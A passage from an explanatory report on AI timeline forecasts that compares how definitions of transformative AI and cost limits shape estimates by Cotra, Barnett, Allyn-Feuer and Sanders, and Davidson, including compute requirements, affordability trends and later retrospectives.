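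Multiplying the central values gives a higher figure than Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the constants from the video-game example and a horizon of 32 seconds (the middle of the short range), the formula gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP. The figures differ because Cotra gave each quantity a range of possible values and took the median of the combined results. A twentyfold difference in compute makes a large difference in cost, but it is small compared with the ten-million-fold gap between her short-horizon and long-horizon medians.

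The definition of a transformative model affects these numbers mainly through *H*. In a 2022 summary of the report, Epoch AI suspected that Cotra would have used the same biological comparisons with a somewhat different definition. That is plausible for *F* and *P*, which come from the brain and from existing networks, but less so for *H*, because a definition that requires only short, repetitive work removes the main reason to expect a long horizon.

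### The other anchors

An *anchor* is a biological quantity that Cotra used as a starting point for estimating the training requirement. The three horizon ranges count as three anchors, all based on the brain's computing power, and she added three more.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in its first 32 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models need far more examples than people do. The genome anchor assumes a model with the brain's computing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a horizon of one to 32 years. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a small worm's.

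| Anchor | Median requirement | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP (10²⁷ before she ruled out cheap models) | 5% |
| Brain, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Brain, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Brain, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgment, and she expected other people's to differ. She was more confident about the top of the range than about any single row. She gave an 80% probability that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, and a 90% probability that the evolution amount or less would be.

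Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set bounds, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. Fabien Roger's simplified 2023 version also uses the anchors only to set upper bounds.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then estimated when a developer could pay for the training. She combined three trends:

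- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until a dollar buys about a million times as much.
- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

In a rough calculation using Cotra's 2025 starting price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms have halved the compute requirement every 2.5 years since 2020, that run achieves as much as 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have with 2020 methods. Effective compute then grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest economy is worth $24 trillion in 2025 and grows by 3% a year, spending reaches its ceiling around 2042, and effective compute grows more slowly after that.

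On these assumptions, a developer could afford the short-horizon median in about 2035, the medium-horizon median in about 2044 and the long-horizon median in about 2058. The short- and long-horizon requirements differ by a factor of ten million, but their dates are only 23 years apart. While spending is still growing quickly, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by about two and a half years.

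Cotra did this with her full range of requirements instead of the medians. According to Epoch AI, she got a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra counts a training run as affordable if some developer would be willing to pay for it. The ceiling of 1% of GDP reaches about $400 billion by 2042, and a run at that price would still count. The resulting model would fail an affordability condition with a $100 million limit, like the one applied to the hundred-person system.

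One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released the report, pointed out that the method still works for someone who thinks data, rather than computation, is the bottleneck. That person would start with a much higher requirement and reduce it at the rate they expect developers to get better at collecting data.

### Why Cotra ruled out very cheap models

Some of the anchors assign some probability to requirements so low that developers could already have met them. Cotra reduced that probability, and this adjustment is where cost affects her estimate of what a model can do.

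Cotra used AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, as a comparison. Its training run was the largest of 2019, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. If a transformative model needed no more than that, she argued, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least trained models with an enormous economic impact, and no company had done either.

She therefore treated any requirement below 10²³ FLOP as practically impossible. She did not reduce the probability of requirements above 10²⁷ FLOP, since training at that scale would have cost about $10 billion in 2020. Between those limits, the reduction shrinks as the requirement rises. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability and the short-horizon anchor about 10%, while the others lost less than 5%. These reductions have little effect on the median date, which depends mostly on the middle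 anchors, but they lower the chance of a very early arrival.

Cotra also thought the lifetime anchor fitted badly with how economies usually change. If it were right, the yearly value AI adds to the economy could jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions almost at once. In that case, she would have expected investors to value AI companies more highly and AI to be more useful already. She thought such a jump was less likely because markets tend to be efficient and progress tends to be smooth, though she didn't claim that either is always true.

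The argument uses a low price as evidence without making a high price part of the definition. If a company had trained a transformative model for $500,000 the following week, the model would have met Cotra's definition, and she would have been wrong about the cost. A definition that required a minimum amount of training compute would exclude the same model, however much it changed the world.

The argument is strongest when many companies could afford the training, had reason to expect a profit and had time to try. Cotra's video-game learner doesn't meet the second condition. She wasn't surprised that nobody had built it, because few companies would pay $200 million for a model that learns games. A transformative model would be worth far more than its training cost, so its absence is stronger evidence.

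She used similar reasoning against the genome anchor. If a model needed only as many parameters as a genome has bytes, the video-game learner would have cost less than $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex new skills in this way, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor. This argument is stronger than the one about transformative models because people had made the attempt.

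One reader of the draft asked which highly valuable models should have appeared first if a transformative one were within reach. Self-driving cars were the obvious example. Their developers had spent far more than AlphaStar's training budget and still didn't have a product that could replace drivers. If even a valuable, well-funded application can take that long, the absence of a product is weaker evidence of how much computation the product needs.

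Another reader suspected that the money had been spent on things other than large training runs. They guessed that the networks in self-driving cars and call-centre software had at least a hundred times fewer parameters than GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020. If so, those companies had never tested what a very large training run could do, and a billion dollars spent on vehicles and salaries doesn't show that a billion-dollar training run would fail.

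The evidence is seriously weak in the upper part of the range, because nobody had tried anything close to 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-3 and AlphaStar each took roughly 10²³ FLOP. The only evidence against a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP was that no company had thought the attempt worth about $1 billion, and companies could have been wrong. Cotra's sliding scale partly allows for this by applying the smallest discount where the evidence is weakest.

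Her definition of the requirement also allows researchers two to five years to work out how to train the model with the methods of the time. Even if 10²⁴ FLOP had been enough in 2020, and affordable, the model could still have been several years away, because researchers might not have finished designing the training.

Cotra's cutoff also applies only to the algorithms of 2020, and she noted that better methods might later bring the requirement below 10²³ FLOP. However, each larger model that fails to transform the economy makes it less likely that its amount of computation was enough, at least with its developer's methods. Google's PaLM, for example, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 25 times as much as AlphaStar, and economic growth did not jump.

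### A lower threshold in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it arrives by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%.

One reason was that she had a more specific and somewhat lower threshold in mind. When she wrote the report, she imagined that a transformative model would have to do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in scientific research. By 2022 she thought it might be enough for AI to do most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering, because AI progress would then speed up so much that systems able to do the rest would soon follow.

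Her other reasons concerned how soon developers could reach a given threshold. She had become less sure that they would need to train models specifically to be good learners, which made short horizons more plausible. She expected useful AI products to attract more money and researchers. Models had also kept improving as developers made them larger. However, she had overestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and correcting this moved her estimate later.

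The lower threshold partly explains the shorter horizon. Machine-learning engineering is largely programming, which is easier to train for with short horizons because a developer can often tell within minutes whether a piece of code works. In the rough calculation above, moving from a medium horizon to a short one brings the date forward from 2044 to 2035. That nine-year shift is nearly as large as Cotra's whole revision, but her update also rests on other changes, and part of the shortening of the horizon would apply to the old threshold too.

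The lower threshold may have made her forecast more accurate or only changed what she was forecasting, depending on what happens after AI takes over AI research. If automated researchers quickly produce systems that can do all other remote work, AI will reach both thresholds within a few years of each other, and the old one was needlessly strict. If progress then stalls for lack of chips, data or laboratory experiments, the two could be decades apart. In that case, a date of 2040 for the new threshold would be consistent with 2050 or later for the old one.

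Others wanted to forecast a different event. The reader who defended the method to people worried about data called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, but he would have used it to forecast the "point of no return", after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out. That point could come well before growth speeds up tenfold, in which case the same trends in price, algorithms and spending would give an earlier date.

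### Barnett's estimate from human text

In 2023, Matthew Barnett proposed another way to estimate the requirement, based on how well models imitate human writing. Researchers can predict fairly accurately how a language model's errors shrink as its training computation grows. As the errors shrink, a judge has to read more of the model's writing to distinguish it from a person's.

Suppose a perfect judge is reading a text to decide whether a scientist or a model wrote it, and each word-fragment raises the odds in favour of the right answer by an average of 1%. The judge needs about 460 fragments, less than a page, to reach odds of 100 to 1. If a better model reduces the gain to 0.05% per fragment, the judge needs about 9,200 fragments, the length of a scientific paper. A model that can write a whole paper without being detected should be about as good at writing papers as the scientists it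 imitates. Barnett's method estimates how much training computation a model needs to reach that point.

Barnett treated the resulting distribution as an upper bound, because imitation that good may be sufficient for transformative work without being necessary. A model could make a scientific discovery and describe it in a style no scientist would use. The judge would identify the model at once, but the discovery would be just as valuable. Developers can also train a model directly on a task, for instance by rewarding correct proofs, which may take less computation than teaching it to imitate everything about human writing. He therefore centred his own estimate near 10³² FLOP, lower than the method alone would suggest.

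The upper bound assumes that errors keep shrinking at the same rate in models far larger than any researchers have measured, and that the work can be done in text. Even if a model could write perfect chemistry papers, someone would still have to run the experiments, and an economy can't double in two and a half years without physical work like this.

Barnett's 10³² FLOP lies between Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon medians, which is reassuring because he didn't start from the brain. But the estimates aren't strictly comparable, because his assumes algorithms three years newer than hers. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 10³² FLOP in 2023 achieves as much as about 3 × 10³³ FLOP in 2020, which would make his estimate about a tenth of Cotra's medium-horizon figure and several hundred times her short-horizon one.

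### What the report got wrong

By 2026, a median in the 2050s looked late to most AI forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) concluded that most of Cotra's assumptions had held up well but that her date was about twenty years too late.

He thinks her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, were close on spending and on the price of computation. They left out the growing length of training runs, but this had a smaller effect. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they expected.

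Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because nobody can directly optimise the training of something that doesn't exist yet.

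That caution explains only part of the error. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, so her estimate would have been far too low even if she had used the study's figure unchanged. Alexander blames the choice of task, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching a 2012 program but still had many left to find for the most advanced models.

If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, the medium-horizon date in the rough calculation would move from 2044 to 2032. Getting the same date at Cotra's slower rate of progress would require lowering the threshold by a factor of about 25,000. A more careful recalculation by John Crox gives a similar result. He put measured growth rates into Davidson's model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, and Alexander reports that the median date moved from 2043 to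 2030.

So the definition isn't needed to explain why the forecast now looks late, though the evidence for this isn't conclusive. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so Alexander was comparing Cotra's date with newer forecasts. The error in the forecast growth of effective compute has been measured, but the twenty years are an estimate. Alexander also wrote about AGI, whereas Cotra's definition requires the economy to grow ten times as fast.

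Alexander also argues that recent systems have ruled out the short-horizon anchor. METR's tests showed that AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take them hours, yet AGI hadn't arrived. But METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's *H* is how much experience the model needs in training before anyone can tell whether a change has helped. A model trained mostly to predict the next word can complete tasks that take people hours, which, if anything, suggests that short-horizon training goes further than Cotra expected.

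He points out that the choice of horizon hardly affects the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would give almost the same median. He can't tell whether this vindicates averaging many anchors or was just luck.

Critics had identified some of the weaknesses earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two numbers. He had the falling price of chips in mind, and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the trends in prices and algorithms. With a range for each, it would have put more probability on early dates. It gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by the date that was the median forecast when Alexander was writing.

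Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had a more basic objection: he expected researchers to discover a new approach that would make calculations based on existing methods irrelevant. Alexander thinks this has not happened, but credits Yudkowsky with the right conclusion about timing. In February 2026, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputed even Alexander's qualified praise for the report.

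The definition could still affect how we judge Cotra's forecast. Suppose that in 2030 AI can do everything a remote worker can, but slow adoption, regulation and a shortage of chips hold economic growth to 5% a year. Most people would say that AGI had arrived and that Cotra's forecast of 2050 was twenty years too late. But by her test of tenfold growth, a transformative model would not yet exist, and her forecast might still be reasonable.

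## A definition that requires AI to be cheap: the "less than 1% by 2043" paper

In her 2022 update, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at about 50%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%. They disagreed with her about technology, but they also required the AI to be cheap, while Cotra's definition allowed a model that cost any amount to train.

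Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy's worldviews contest and adopted the contest's definition of AGI, which requires AI that developers can "quickly and affordably" train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They stress that this is a much higher bar than "expensive superhuman AGI or cheap but uneven AGI". A machine smarter than any scientist would not qualify if an hour of its work cost $1,000, nor would a machine that did half of all jobs very cheaply but couldn't do the rest.

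### The $25-an-hour test

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set human cost at $25 an hour per human-equivalent. This amount has to cover the computation that runs the system, a robot body if the job needs one, and a share of the training cost. Karnofsky's clause about human-like cost covers only the running cost.

A humanoid robot body that costs $1 million and works 8,000 hours a year for five years would use up the whole allowance of $25 an hour, before software and repairs. At $50,000, it would cost $1.25 an hour.

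The training cost per hour of work depends on how many hours the system works. Suppose training costs $10 billion. If the system works 1 million hours, as much as 500 full-time employees work in a year, training alone costs $10,000 an hour, which is 400 times the $25 limit. If it works 10 billion hours, as much as 5 million employees work in a year, training costs $1 an hour, which leaves $24 for everything else.

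This reverses the break-even calculation for the hundred-person system by fixing the price and solving for the hours. With a number attached, the affordability condition therefore works much like a cost-recovery condition, and a system that passes with many customers can fail with few. The condition is also somewhat circular, because the number of customers depends on the price, and the price depends on how many customers share the training cost.

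The $25-an-hour limit is strict enough to exclude the hundred-person system, which an employer would happily buy. The system cost $25 an hour just to run, so any training cost puts it over the limit. If its developer kept all of the training hardware busy for two years of ordinary working hours, the $1 billion training bill would add about $17 an hour, for a total of $42. That is less than half of the $100 an hour that the skilled office workers in the example cost.

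For AI that could do nearly all jobs, training cost would probably be the smallest of the three items, because it would be spread over an enormous number of hours of work. The forecast depends much more on what the system costs to run.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the arrival of transformative AGI into ten events and estimated the probability of each by 2043, assuming that all the earlier ones had happened. The probability that all ten happen is the product of these conditional probabilities. This report adds the column of running products and the labels in the last column to their list.

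| Event by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier events | Running product | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | Capability |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% | Capability and training time |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Cost |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | Cost and capability |
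| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | Supply, and so cost |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | Outside events |
| AI-caused delay doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% | Outside events |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% | Outside events |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% | Outside events |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% | Outside events |

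The third event is the least likely of the ten. Setting its probability to 1, which in effect removes the limit on running cost, raises the forecast from 0.4% to 2.5%. Setting the robot step to 1 as well raises it to 4.2%, and doing the same for the chips and power step raises it to 9.0%. Together, the three steps that involve cost lower the forecast by a factor of about 23.

A forecaster could also drop the second event, since it comes partly from the word "quickly" in the contest's definition. That would leave a 60% chance that researchers find the algorithms and a 38% chance that nothing derails them, which multiply to 23%.

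These figures are rough and probably too low for a definition without a price limit, because the steps affect each other. One author explained in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper that the derailment estimates are so pessimistic because transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043 at all, will probably come near the end of the period. A war in 2036 could easily delay it past the deadline. Without a price limit, AGI could arrive earlier, and the same war would matter less.

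The forecast also depends on the exact price limit. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the running cost in 2043 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 100. A 16% chance that the cost falls below $25 an hour then implies a median of about $2,500 an hour. Raising the limit to $2,500 would increase the probability of that step to 50% and the whole forecast to about 1.2%.

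### Are the ten steps separate?

The most detailed criticism in the forum discussion came from a commenter whom the authors addressed as Paul. He thought they had multiplied things that they should have added. If five quantities each follow a bell curve, and success requires only that their sum be above average, the chance is one half. Requiring each of the five to be above average lowers the estimate to 1 in 32, or about 3%.

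The author replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities, each of which already assumes success in the earlier steps. Paul answered that the same objection applies to conditional probabilities, and he is right. The chain rule gives the probability that all ten events happen, whether or not they are independent, but this equals the probability of transformative AGI only if transformative AGI requires all ten. If a very good result on one step can make up for a poor result on another, the product leaves out some of the routes to success.

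Several of the steps do seem to trade off in this way. The number of new chips and power stations the world needs depends on how much computation each human-equivalent uses, so a much more efficient algorithm could make a massive expansion unnecessary. Paul similarly argued that a highly capable AI might manage with existing robot bodies, whereas a weak one would need bodies far better than a human's.

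The author doubted that existing robots were good enough for most jobs, even with a human-level mind in control. He pointed out that plenty of people around the world would gladly operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, but almost nobody hires them to. This is a good argument because it tests the body separately from the software. Paul accepted that human-level AI would need cheap, human-like bodies, and said he had meant a higher level of ability.

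Even the first step includes cost, though it seems to be only about capability. When Paul asked what the 60% referred to, the author said it was the chance of having algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with "realistic amounts of time and compute". Paul objected that algorithms and computation mostly substitute for each other. He thought the methods of 2013 could have done almost anything that machine learning could do in 2023, given far more computation and some fiddling.

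Another commenter took this to an extreme and imagined training a model with 10⁵⁰ FLOP, more than any physically possible chips could supply. The model would learn to predict all the data people have ever produced and to play every game, and developers would then train it on particular tasks. The commenter gave this plan an 80% chance of producing AGI with 2023 algorithms and a 50% chance with 2013 algorithms. Raising the first step from 60% to 80%, with the three cost steps still at 1, increases the forecast from 9% to 12%.

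The dispute over the second step is about how much calendar time training takes. Paul thought long delays unlikely because people learn most physical skills within ten years, and a developer can run tens of thousands of copies that learn in parallel. He estimated that existing methods might need about 10,000 consecutive rounds of practice, or roughly a year if each round lasts an hour. A person becomes a competent researcher after about 20 years of experience, so a system working at ten times human speed could do it in two.

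The author agreed with nearly all of this but thought that needing to interact with the real world would slow training. AlphaZero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, could practise very quickly because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and tell who won. But developers of self-driving cars have only imperfect simulations, and they need test drivers and human labellers to find out which actions were mistakes. He struggled to imagine an AI learning to be the world's best swimming instructor by practising on huge numbers of children at once. Still, he said he was open to a figure above 40%.

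He also argued that the final probability was small because of uncertainty. None of the ten estimates is below 16% or above 95%, so none is extreme, and he thought Paul was taking the more confident position. But multiplying many moderate estimates can give an extreme result. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and ten at 60% to 0.6%. A forecaster who splits the same event into more steps without raising the estimate for each will get a lower final probability.

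### What an hour of work costs to run

The 16% estimate starts from the brain, as Cotra's forecast did, but puts the computing requirement far higher. As Paul reads the paper, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed 1 million to 10 million FLOP each time a synapse, a connection between two nerve cells, passes on a signal. That puts the whole brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, while Cotra's transformative model needed about 10¹⁶.

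On the chips from the hundred-person example, a system that needs Cotra's 10¹⁶ FLOP per second costs $25 an hour. One that needed 10²⁰ would cost $250,000 an hour, and one that needed 10²¹ would cost $2.5 million. Getting from $2.5 million to $25 would take a 100,000-fold improvement, which matches the five orders of magnitude the paper requires from software and hardware together. That whole gap comes from the difference between the two estimates of how much computation the brain does.

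Paul thought experience with AI ruled out the higher estimate as a guide. If that estimate were right, matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had used, but AI systems already matched people on many measurable visual tasks. The control software in Boston Dynamics' walking robots also seemed to outperform small animals while using about one FLOP per synapse.

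The author replied that the paper doesn't treat the brain as a limit. He said AI was already vastly better than people at some tasks, and he expected early AGI to be "expensive and uneven". He also didn't believe that an AI would need to simulate neurons precisely. Paul then asked why the cost of modelling a neuron would be relevant to the cost of automating a job, and wondered whether the authors had the hardest profession in mind.

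That would make the estimate easier to defend, because whether AI meets a definition covering nearly all tasks depends on the expensive ones. Suppose an AI does 90% of the world's working hours at $1 an hour and the remaining 10% at $200. It fails the test because a tenth of the work costs eight times the limit, even though its average cost is about $21 an hour and it would have changed the economy beyond recognition.

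Progress since 2023 makes the paper's 16% estimate look low. At the rates Cotra assumed in 2020, a 100,000-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023 and arrive in 2044, just after the paper's deadline. With the faster algorithmic progress that Alexander reported in his retrospective, it would take a little over eight years and arrive in 2031. However, his figure describes training, and the cost of running a model may fall at a different pace.

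Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output for GPT-4 when it launched in March 2023, and $10 for GPT-5, a much more capable model, in August 2025. Companies can set prices below cost, but Epoch AI estimates that while GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model, the company's revenue exceeded what it spent on computation to run its models.

A token is the wrong unit for the $25 test, though, because an employer pays for finished work. Customers also pay for the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer. If GPT-4 answered a question in 500 tokens, the answer cost 3 cents. If GPT-5 used 6,000 tokens on the same question, most of them reasoning, the answer cost 6 cents, twice as much, even though the price per token was a sixth of GPT-4's.

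Whether the price of completed work is falling depends on the task. For a task that models could already do in 2023, a customer can now usually pay less by choosing a small, cheap model. A task that only the newest models can do has no earlier price for comparison, and developers often reach new abilities by letting a model reason for longer, which uses more tokens. At $10 per million tokens, a model that needs a million tokens to do an hour of a person's work costs $10 and meets the definition's limit on running cost, while one that needs ten million costs $100 and exceeds it. Because the definition requires AI to do nearly all tasks, the cost of tasks that only the newest models can do matters more to the forecast than the falling price of older ones.

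### Systems that matter without being cheap

An AI system could decide a war, make a major discovery or cause a catastrophe at a price far above $25 an hour. Suppose a system costs $1 million an hour, 40,000 times that limit, and a government runs it for 1,000 hours to find a way into an enemy's military networks. The total is $1 billion, less than the price of a modern destroyer, and the government would consider it well worth paying. A laboratory might pay as much for a single discovery, and a system too expensive to use often could still cause a catastrophe.

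Such tasks may also have no human cost to compare against, for example if no team of people could break into the network at any price. The contest's definition includes "strategically valuable" tasks, but a limit based on hourly wages suits routine work much better.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set one-off uses of this kind aside because the contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, but they didn't claim that less capable AI would be unimportant. In the discussion, one of them said they would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition, such as AI as smart as humans or AI that more than doubles world GDP. They also expected AI to become "wildly more powerful" over the coming decades and considered AI safety an important and neglected problem. Their 0.4% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of dangerous AI by 2043.

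Paul found the contest's definition too extreme to be useful. He argued that there will probably always be some task AI can't do, just as there are tasks humans can't do, and that an AI would be wrong to conclude from those human limits that human economies must grow slowly. He preferred to ask when AI would have as much economic impact as a simulated human available at a given price, which is close to the definition in *Self driving car bets*. His version still includes a price, but it lets a system make up for tasks it can't do with strengths elsewhere.

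An expensive system could also speed up the development of a cheap one. If AI that costs $1,000 an hour can do the work of a top chip designer or machine-learning researcher, companies will pay for it, and it will help produce cheaper AI. Both sides agreed that they disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself.

The authors allowed for some of this but thought an early AGI would come too late to help much with physical construction. In another exchange about the paper, they argued that if training an early AGI takes between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations, that AGI can't have helped build the chips that trained it. Only its less capable or more expensive predecessors could have, and the authors saw no sign that these would cause a huge, rapid increase in the construction of chip factories and power stations.

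This reasoning is sound for the first AGI, but the first AGI would probably fail the paper's test. If it appeared in 2033 at $10,000 an hour, developers would have ten years to use it to lower the cost. The probability of getting below $25 an hour by 2043 would depend heavily on how good the expensive version was at research and how quickly people could build what it designed.

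## Forecasts that use a series of milestones instead of one threshold

An AI system that is too weak or too expensive to count as transformative can still help people build one that does. It might write code for the later system or generate revenue to fund its training. A forecast with a single threshold has to leave this help out or add it separately. Since 2023, several forecasters have built models that track AI through intermediate levels of ability.

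### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a model of this kind on Cotra's training requirement. He used it to estimate how many years would pass between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. He defined a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a person does with their brain, which includes a plumber's decision about which pipe to open but not the physical work of opening it. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020.

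His best guess was that AI able to do all of these tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with the algorithms of 2020, and that AI able to do 20% of them would take 10³² FLOP. He called the ratio between the two, a factor of 10,000, the *effective FLOP gap*. He admitted that the 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary. One success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI might already be close to transforming the economy. AI that did 20% of the work would add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP.

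The time to cross the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson calculated effective compute by multiplying the quality of the algorithms, the FLOP that a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. In a simple version of the model with human effort alone, effective compute grows about threefold a year and the crossing takes eight years. The full model has more bottlenecks, which lengthen the crossing to 12 years. It also includes AI's work on chips, algorithms and the wider economy, which shortens the crossing to five. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions, and the median crossing time was about three years.

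The lower milestones affect the date of the last one. Investment speeds up once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, because by then investors have noticed what it is worth. If full automation still requires 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap between that requirement and the one for automating 20% of tasks makes full automation arrive earlier. This is because AI that can do 20% of tasks needs less training, so it appears sooner and has longer to speed up research.

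Davidson compared his dates with those from Cotra's method for three training requirements:

| FLOP to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Effective FLOP gap | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 1,000 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 10,000 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 1,000,000 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement a million-fold delays the date by 19 years under Cotra's method and by 12 under Davidson's. The final threshold matters less in his model because weaker systems help developers reach it, and he assumed a wider gap between those systems and the threshold where the requirement was higher. The comparison understates how much earlier his dates are, since Cotra's are for transformative AI and his are for full automation of cognitive work, which he considered harder to achieve.

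### What "readily" requires

Davidson's milestones refer to tasks that AI can "readily" perform. An AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and working practices, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. For example, an AI that could process insurance claims only after an insurer had spent four years reorganising its records would not meet this definition. If the reorganisation were profitable and took only six months, the AI would meet it, even if the insurer never started.

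"Readily automate" also requires enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who does the task. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. A system that could perform every task would still automate almost none of them if only one computer was large enough to run it. Davidson found that this requirement rarely causes a delay in his model, because the hardware needed to train an AI can then run many copies of it.

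His definition gives no price for running the AI. The full version of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, explains that enough computation to match a human brain already cost only about $10 an hour. The calculation uses a chip that rents for $1 an hour and performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could not leave out running cost, because they assumed that the brain does at least 100,000 times as much computation.

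Davidson cautioned that heavy demand for chips could push their price back up, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. If it were, he thought it would be more meaningful to track when automation becomes profitable. His definition already partly accounts for profitability, because no organisation would profit from reorganising its work around an AI that cost more than its staff. The word "readily" therefore covers running cost but, unlike Cotra's, his definition doesn't include training cost.

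### How wide is the gap?

Davidson had only weak evidence for the factor of 10,000. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies a factor of about 100,000. He got a smaller factor, about 100, from brain sizes. People whose brains are 10% larger score about five IQ points higher, and he extended this trend "heroically", as he put it. If the first 20% of tasks needed only short-horizon training and the rest needed long horizons, the factor would be above 100,000. He considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

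The most serious objection in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed critique of the study, is that much of this evidence concerns progress within one activity, which is a poor guide to the size of the gap. The gap is supposed to measure how much harder the hardest paid cognitive task is for AI than the easiest ones. AI has gone from beginner to world champion at Go, for example, while barely starting on other kinds of work. The reviewer preferred comparisons between activities, such as the finding that language models seem likely to master some tests with about 10,000 times less training computation than others.

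The reviewer also thought that Davidson had averaged figures that were minimums. If one piece of evidence shows that the gap is at least 100 and another shows that it is at least 10,000, then the gap is at least 10,000, whatever the average. The reviewer's objection is correct, and it suggests a wider gap. In Davidson's model, a wider gap would take longer to cross, and the crossing would start earlier.

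A further objection applies to every forecast that states its requirement in effective compute. Davidson assumed that a better algorithm multiplies the value of computation by the same factor at any scale. The reviewer cited measurements in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over an older design as training runs grew. If that pattern held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, such a change of design would be worth about 150 times more at the larger scale. "10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms" would then be a poor guide to how much computation a developer with later algorithms needs.

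### Less training and more thinking

A developer can also reach a milestone with less training by letting the AI think for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

He estimated that by the time someone completes a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP, there will be enough hardware to run about ten trillion copies of the resulting AI, which is more workers than anyone needs. A developer could instead stop training at 10³⁴ FLOP and use the spare hardware to let each copy think for longer. In his example, hardware that could run 100 billion copies of the fully trained system instead does the work of one billion, which is still a huge workforce. The developer has replaced a hundredfold increase in training computation with a hundredfold increase in the computation used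 to run each copy.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, expresses the same exchange as a formula:

equivalent training = *C* × *ι*^(1/*m*)

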